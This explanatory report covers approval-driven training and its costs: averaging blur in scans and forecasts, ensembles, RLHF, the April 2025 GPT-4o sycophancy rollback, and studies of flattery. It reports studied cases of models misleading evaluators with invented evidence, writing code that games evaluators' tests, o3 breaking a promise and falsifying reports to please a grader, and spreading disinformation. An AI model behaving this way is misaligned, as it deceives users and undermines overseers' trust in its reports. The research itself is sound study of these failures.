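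In a second task, converting pelvic MRI into CT images, diffusion produced false organ shapes and textures. These also faded with averaging, but regression blurred the organs and created some artefacts of its own. This test included only four patients.

The study is good evidence that a scan can look less real and be slightly more useful, but it converted one kind of scan into another rather than reconstructing scans from raw data, and software, not radiologists, looked for the lesions. The advantage also depends on the task. For brain tumours in another dataset, overlap was nearly the same with regression (83.3%) and diffusion (83.2%). A scan with low average error isn't necessarily useful either. One competing model, Ea-GAN, had a better signal-to-noise ratio than another, SelfRDB, but lower lesion overlap (43% compared with 56%).

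### Weather forecasts

Smoothing left the brain lesions mostly intact, but it can remove a storm from a forecast. Suppose 40 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, each equally likely, and floods start at 30 mm. Forecasting 20 mm for each town gives the lowest average squared error, 20² = 400 per town, but that outcome will not happen and the forecast gives no sign of a flood. A forecast that puts the whole storm over one town at random has a squared error of 0 or 1,600 per town, or 800 on average. Meteorologists call this the double penalty because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it fell.

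*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows how training on squared error leads a model to blur. For a weather variable with a natural variance of 1 and a forecast with standard deviation *σ* and correlation *ρ* with the truth, the expected squared error is *σ*² + 1 − 2*σρ*, which is lowest when *σ* = *ρ*. The forecast with the lowest error therefore varies less when the weather is less predictable. Its error is 1 − *ρ*², while a forecast with the same correlation and full natural variation has an error of 2(1 − *ρ*), which is larger by a factor of 2/(1 + *ρ*). The realistic forecast's error is thus about 5% larger when the correlation is 0.9 and 33% larger when it is 0.5, and it approaches twice the minimum as the correlation falls to zero.

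Small features disappear first because the same displacement is larger relative to their size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that misplacing a thunderstorm system by 50 km carries 1,600 times the penalty of misplacing a planet-sized wave by the same distance.

Subich and colleagues tested a remedy on GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on squared error. Its five-day forecasts had lost much of the variation at scales below about 1,250 km. They retrained it with a modified error measure that penalizes weak features and misplaced features separately, which lowered that limit to about 160 km. For tropical cyclones in the summer of 2022, the two versions predicted position equally well, since large-scale winds steer storms. But the original made the storms too weak, especially in longer-range forecasts, and the retrained version largely corrected this. Anyone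 deciding whether to evacuate would want the sharper forecast, even though the formula implies that it has a larger squared error unless its correlation with the actual weather also improved.

Forecasts of rain over the next hour or two have the same difficulty. According to *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026), models that predict an average become almost unable to detect the heaviest rain as the forecast extends further ahead. Generative models, which produce one plausible outcome, preserve the heavy rain, but their forecasts can drift off the storm's track.

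### Showing many realistic samples

The conflict applies to a single output, so a tool can partly avoid it by producing many. Of 100 realistic forecasts for the two towns, about half would put 40 mm of rain over the first and half over the second. Each looks like real weather, and together they give each town a 50% chance of flooding. Users who need the lowest squared error can take the average, which is still 20 mm for each town.

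Forecasters call such a set an ensemble and often score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the members themselves. Lower is better, so an ensemble gets credit for spread, but only as much as the uncertainty justifies. In the +1/−1 example, the ensemble does better than either single answer:

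| Answer | Mean squared error | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One random +1 or −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Many random values, half +1 and half −1 | 1 (for their average) | 0.5 |

In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a Google DeepMind model directly on this score. Its 56-member ensembles outperformed those of GenCast, an earlier generative model that had beaten the leading physics-based system. DeepMind's ensemble model for cyclones gave, on average, at least a day more lead time than leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025, according to the *Nature* abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. It can produce up to 1,000 forecasts at a time, which capture rare events better than the usual 50.

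Ensembles of AI forecasts also did well on Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, while the two main physics-based ensembles put landfall at least a day too late. Because the physics-based systems were also ensembles, this is evidence for the AI models and not for ensembles as such.

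An ensemble's spread conveys the uncertainty only if the ensemble is well calibrated. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) notes that generative rain models learn the rainfall probabilities of their training sample, which may contain too many wet cases. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) reports that its model and earlier ones tend instead to underestimate rain, and that a common correction adds rain regardless of the input. Users can also bring back the blur by averaging the ensemble members into one map. *ForeSay* (2026) instead combines the members by a form of voting to keep areas of heavy rain sharp.

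Generating many samples is less promising for scans. Rassmann and colleagues doubt that differences between diffusion samples are a useful guide to uncertainty if those differences mostly reflect imitated noise. Radiologists also presumably lack the time to compare dozens of versions of each scan.

### Why text is different

The theorem does not apply directly to text. Two sentences have no average, and people usually judge a factual answer as right or wrong, not by its distance from the truth. There is no conflict in the +1/−1 example under that standard, because a random guess is right half the time and no other answer does better.

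Matching the real distribution of answers can also reduce accuracy when one of two answers is more likely. If the truth is +1 in 70% of cases, always answering +1 is right 70% of the time. Answering +1 in a random 70% of cases, to match the real distribution, is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But the second set of answers is not more fluent, more confident or easier to act on, so this differs from the conflict between usability and accuracy that chatbot users face.

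Text can also express uncertainty and still look natural, because "it could be either" is an ordinary English sentence, whereas a blurred scan does not look like a real one. Cohen and colleagues mention text only as a possible subject for future work, and neither theorem rules out a chatbot that is both readable and honest about its uncertainty.

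## Training models on human approval

Whether a chatbot is honest about its uncertainty depends largely on how its developer trained it. Most developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. If those people prefer long, confident answers that agree with them, the model can learn to give such answers whether or not they are right.

### How preference training works

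A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next and has three steps:

1. Raters see two or more answers to the same question and pick the best. They may be paid workers, users of a public website or other AI models.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, which should be higher for answers that raters would pick.
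3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

When the raters are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices.

None of these steps requires anyone to look up the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, which experts with unlimited time could establish; the approval raters give it after a few minutes; and the approval the reward model predicts. Training directly raises only the predicted approval. Accuracy can therefore be lost when raters miss an error, and again when the reward model has too little information to tell which answers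 they approved for being right.

### A worked example

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to another. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

Suppose raters give an answer 1 point for being correct, but only if they can check it, and always give 0.8 points for a confident tone. If they can check 30% of answers, a correct but hedged answer scores 0.3 on average and a wrong but confident one scores 0.8. The difference is 0.5, so raters prefer the wrong answer in about 62% of comparisons. If they can check every answer, the correct one leads by 0.2 and they prefer it in about 55% of comparisons.

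| Share of answers raters can check | Average score, correct and hedged | Score, wrong and confident | Comparisons the wrong answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 62% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 45% |

These raters value correctness more than confidence. The wrong answer wins only because they can always see confidence and can't always see correctness.

Training can also exaggerate the raters' bias. Raters choose the wrong answer over the hedged one 62% of the time, but a model that only maximizes its score would give the wrong answer every time. Developers usually limit how far training can change the model, which reduces the effect.

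A correct and confident answer scores higher still, at 1.1 on average. Training therefore encourages the model to sound confident when it can answer correctly, which is what most users want. But when it can't, sounding confident still adds 0.8 to the score. Calibration suffers first, because the model's answers sound equally confident in both cases.

### What raters reward

Raters do favor confident answers, though the 0.8 bonus is an invented figure. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive a model's answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also skewed people's judgments of which answers contained errors, so asking raters to look for mistakes does not remove the bonus. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual errors and inconsistency.

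Raters also reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or empathetic. The researchers then fitted a logistic model much like the one above, in which each feature raises or lowers an answer's score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices on new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

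Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people would prefer. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with them (sycophantic answers) with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher if the correction also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not use the internet, also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.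 They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so flattery cannot explain their mistakes, and presumably they couldn't tell which answer was true.

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore checked whether agreement was appropriate. They used an AI grader to rate how agreeable the answers were in three public datasets of human preferences: Anthropic's, one from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries to study their differing values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

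| Type of claim by the user | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Two datasets show a clear preference for agreement with valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually right. The Chatbot Arena figure of 23.4 is worrying because people voted for agreement with invalid moral claims far more often than against it. The differences between datasets suggest that the bias depends a good deal on who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data, so they could not measure how much of the bias a model would learn.

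### How much of the bias reaches the model

Sharma and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which preference training improved human evaluators' ratings of answers, although those ratings may reflect the evaluators' biases. In their own tests, its effect on sycophancy was mixed. They had an earlier Claude model write up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Picking from more answers made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But Claude 2 became more likely during its training to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked.

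Wen and colleagues tested whether approval can rise when correctness does not. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on judgments of similar answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

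| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. The trained question-answering model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so carelessness does not explain the result.

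A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The reward models received none of the story, and the language model received only the opening, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The code also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems. The critics reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

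The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions, so they have not shown that the whole effect was an error. But the original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary preference training misleads people. The experiments together fit the worked example well. A reward model that isn't given the story cannot check answers, so correctness earns no points and only a more persuasive argument can raise the score. When the reward model has the story, correct answers earn higher scores.

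Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested published versions of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from each stage of training. They measured three forms of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, adopting the user's opinions, and flattering users who ask for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, by more than five points each.

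These models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and larger models may behave differently. Human approval may also have influenced them earlier in training, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. In all three families, the answers that raters chose were slightly more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, according to Yang and colleagues' measure of the models' internal activity. Preference training still looks like a contributing cause, but fixing only that stage would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

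Some sycophancy arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Training for warmth, persuasion and popularity

A developer can also train directly for a quality that people like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models for warmth. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations to be friendlier and more empathetic while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten answers. The training used no raters or reward models, so the experiment isolates the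 effect of the style.

The researchers tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from starting levels between 4% and 35%. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. The main figure in *Nature*, an increase of 10 to 30 points, is higher than the average for plain questions and presumably describes the worse combinations of model and message.

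A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives an example relevant to emergency medicine. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a myth. A warm model described coughing as "an interesting response" that could sometimes provide relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to make sure that warmth was responsible:

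- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply damaged them.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
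- Instructing models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

The cold-style comparison is the most convincing because it used the same data and procedure. The warm and cold answers may also have differed in other ways, such as how directly they contradicted the user, though this may be part of what people mean by warmth. All five models are now old, and a developer who included examples of warm disagreement in the training data might get a better result. Standard tests would have missed most of the damage, so a developer needs to test a friendly model on messages from upset or mistaken users.

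Experiments on persuasion with real people show a similar pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain in persuasion to the models' ability to find and use large amounts of information quickly. A long list of facts can impress a reader who checks none of them, much as long explanations raised trust in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

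*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so the largest may have started from a low base, and real audiences might be harder to fool. But deception increased despite instructions to stay truthful, which suggests that such instructions are a weak defence when training rewards something else.

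### Learning what the grader wants

Many developers now use AI models or automatic tests as graders, which are cheaper than people and sometimes better at checking facts. But a model can also learn to give answers that an automated grader favours. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness. They did not mention sycophancy to Claude, yet for "social harmony" it instructed the grader to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on instructions that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

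A more general risk is that the model learns to work out what its grader wants and to put that first. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version. One copy read thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other read documents with those preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but could finish only by breaking that promise.

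The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify a report, gave a similar result. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one did in 14 coding tests where the grader and other authorities preferred different, harmless styles. The two versions differed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

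The experiment suggests that some models behave honestly partly because they expect a grader to reward honesty. Such a model could give well-hedged medical advice in a test that visibly rewards caution, then drop the hedges where it expects confidence to score better. The experiment does not show that o3 flattered human raters, because the grader in this run was automated and the beliefs about it were artificial.

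### Changes that help

Giving the model and its grader the information they needed produced the largest measured improvement. In the rerun of the story experiment, supplying the full text accounted for most of the rise from 49% to 72%. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of predicted approval, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

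A better reward model also reduces sycophancy, within limits. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to write sycophantic answers about the hardest misconceptions, generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. With a perfect judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one, the figure fell to about 25%, the cases where the model had not written any truthful answers. Giving Claude 2's reward model a request for truthful answers before it scored anything also reduced sycophancy, but much less than the perfect judge did.

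Expert raters and fact-checking tools should also help, because they increase the share of answers that raters can check. In the worked example, raising that share from 30% to 100% turns a clear win for the wrong answer into a narrow win for the correct one. However, none of these experiments compared experts with other raters, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit may be limited. Their programming evaluators were computer science and engineering students who could run the code, yet they approved 48% of the wrong programs after the model's training. Raters may need more time or better tools as well as expertise.

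Developers can also reward calibration directly. The model gives an answer and states a probability *q* that it is right. It earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then loses the squared difference between *q* and that score. This penalty is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which is highest when *q* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 points if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases, so it would give the model no incentive to report its uncertainty.

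The point for a right answer is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a 0% chance that it was right. With the point included, that answer earns nothing, and the best possible expected reward, *p*², rises with *p*, the chance of being right.

This calculation shows only what the reward encourages. A model may still learn that behavior imperfectly, or be well calibrated only on questions like those in its training. Users would probably benefit if the method worked, since in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's own probabilities helped readers judge answers. But the method needs agreed answers to score against. A developer can use it for trivia, mathematics and diagnoses that a later test confirms, but not for questions such as whether to confront a landlord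 about repairs.

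## User ratings, engagement and leaderboards as measures of quality

When a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant gives better advice on questions with no agreed answer, it relies heavily on how people react. The usual measures are:

| Measure | What it records | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up rate | How often users who rate an answer approve of it | Usually right after reading |
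| A/B test | How ratings and usage differ between users of the new version and users of the old one | Before full release |
| Return visits | How often people come back | Over days or weeks |
| Public preference leaderboard | Which of two models' answers voters prefer | Right after reading |
| Expert spot check | Whether experienced testers think the model behaves as intended | Before release |

Someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about confronting a landlord probably hasn't spoken to the landlord yet, and so doesn't know whether the advice worked. Return visits come later, but people may return because they enjoyed the conversation, whether or not the advice worked. An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so it can show that the new version caused a difference, but only in the metrics the company chose.

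### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used several of these measures in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account of the training changes. OpenAI combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

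Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.15 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.05, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.10. A team that tested the changes one at a time would miss this reversal.

OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge its behavior, said it "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the good test results against a few testers' impressions and released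 the update because users liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated, but the test had no good measure of sycophancy. OpenAI also concluded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments that please someone at first may become annoying when repeated over many conversations.

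OpenAI then committed to blocking a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give spot checks more weight and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

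Removing an agreeable model can also be unpopular. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a warmer and more supportive model, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The April update had been gone for months by then, so these users wanted the version without it. Some may have preferred a model they knew how to work with, but the protests suggest that agreeable models can also satisfy users more over the long term.

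### Approval before and after acting on advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful advice in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for the risk that it would give the user false beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

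According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 of distorting value judgments and 1 in 6,000 of distorting actions. Mild risks of each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude had endorsed what the user already thought, and less often because it had made something up.

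The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

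The researchers inferred what users had done from their messages, which weakens these comparisons. They counted regret as one sign that someone had acted on bad advice, so the low ratings in that group partly reflect how the group was defined. The same may be true of the high ratings for false beliefs, since remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as a sign that someone had adopted a belief. Users also chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

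Even so, there is reason to expect the difference, because someone who sends a message that starts a quarrel soon has evidence that the advice was bad, while someone with a false belief may never find out that it is false. Collecting ratings later, as OpenAI planned, should therefore help more with regrettable actions than with false beliefs.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass the users' preference on to Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out risky answers, generated 32 answers to each and used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as risky as the average answer. This suggests that the reward model did not copy the bias in raw ratings, but did not favor safer answers either. The evidence is limited because the prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent.

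### Advice that takes the user's side

Ratings of real conversations cannot show whether people rate a response higher because it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, then read advice that endorsed or criticized what they had done. Other forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong in every case. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference in average ratings between participants who received endorsement and those who received criticism.

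| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the endorsing advice 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its source more, and were more willing to return to that source. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

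The first two experiments give better evidence than the live chats that people prefer advice that worsens their judgment, because the forum's verdict provides an imperfect standard for who was at fault. In the live chats nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Part of the difference between conditions may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

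In Cheng and colleagues' study, a friendly tone made no significant difference to participants' judgments of the dispute. The study varied tone separately from the verdict, so this result is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models for warmth makes them less accurate. Participants rated advice lower when told it came from an AI than when they believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

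People may not notice this kind of sycophancy because it can sound impartial. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often on average. The models sided with the user in 51% of cases where the Reddit forum had judged that user to be in the wrong, and in 47% of cases involving harmful actions, such as forging a signature, they endorsed the action. These rates count only answers that clearly took a side, which the median model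 did for 885 of 3,027 general requests and 1,432 of 6,560 harmful statements.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticized the comparison with people in a letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect real life, where people also flatter each other. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, but reported that judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. A friend might well be as agreeable as the chatbots, but someone who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion is presumably not looking for a friend's loyalty.

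Meng also warned that less sycophantic models might seem less empathetic and usable, which could reduce adoption. The experiments partly support this, since participants preferred endorsement. The experiments also suggest that a developer could keep a friendly tone while giving franker advice.

Developers publish system cards alongside major models to describe their safety tests. The meaning of a sycophancy score in a system card depends on the test used. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". A model could do well on that test and still tell someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared. To interpret such a claim, a reader needs to know whether the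 test covered personal advice and whether the same test was used on the older models.

### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a sycophantic model can mislead people just by choosing examples that fit what they already believe, without flattery or false statements. The study used a version of a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Many guess "numbers that go up by two", but the rule in this version was "three even numbers".

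Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind a set of three-number sequences and thinks "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. The second is the true rule. With the even numbers from 2 to 20, 8 sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. A sequence picked at random from the 1,000 will almost certainly rule out the first rule, but an agreeable AI might offer 8-10-12, which fits both. If the user assumes the AI picked at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the first rule (1/8 compared with 1/1,000). The user's confidence in the wrong rule then rises from 50% to 99%, even though the example fits the true rule and the user's reasoning is sound.

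Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let *p*(*h* | *d*₀) be the probability of a hypothesis *h* after the first evidence *d*₀, and let *d*₁ be an example that the AI picks to fit the user's guess. If users guess each hypothesis with probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) over all users equals *p*(*h* | *d*₀). As a group, users learn nothing from the AI, but each one becomes more certain of their initial guess.

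In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, they saw a sequence, guessed its rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The model's instructions differed between groups.

| How the model chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
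| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the model had about the same effect as when it was instructed to confirm the guess. In a fifth group, whose model was instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, 11.8% of people found the rule. Which sequences people saw therefore seemed to matter more than praise.

Participants did not rate the model, so the experiment does not show which version they would have preferred. But a company that asked users how confident they felt would have ranked the ordinary chatbot far above the one that helped most people find the rule. The task was also abstract and took about five minutes, and people with a real stake in the answer might look harder for counterexamples. The model may have given confirming examples because it treated its job as checking guesses.

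### Length, formatting and tone on leaderboards

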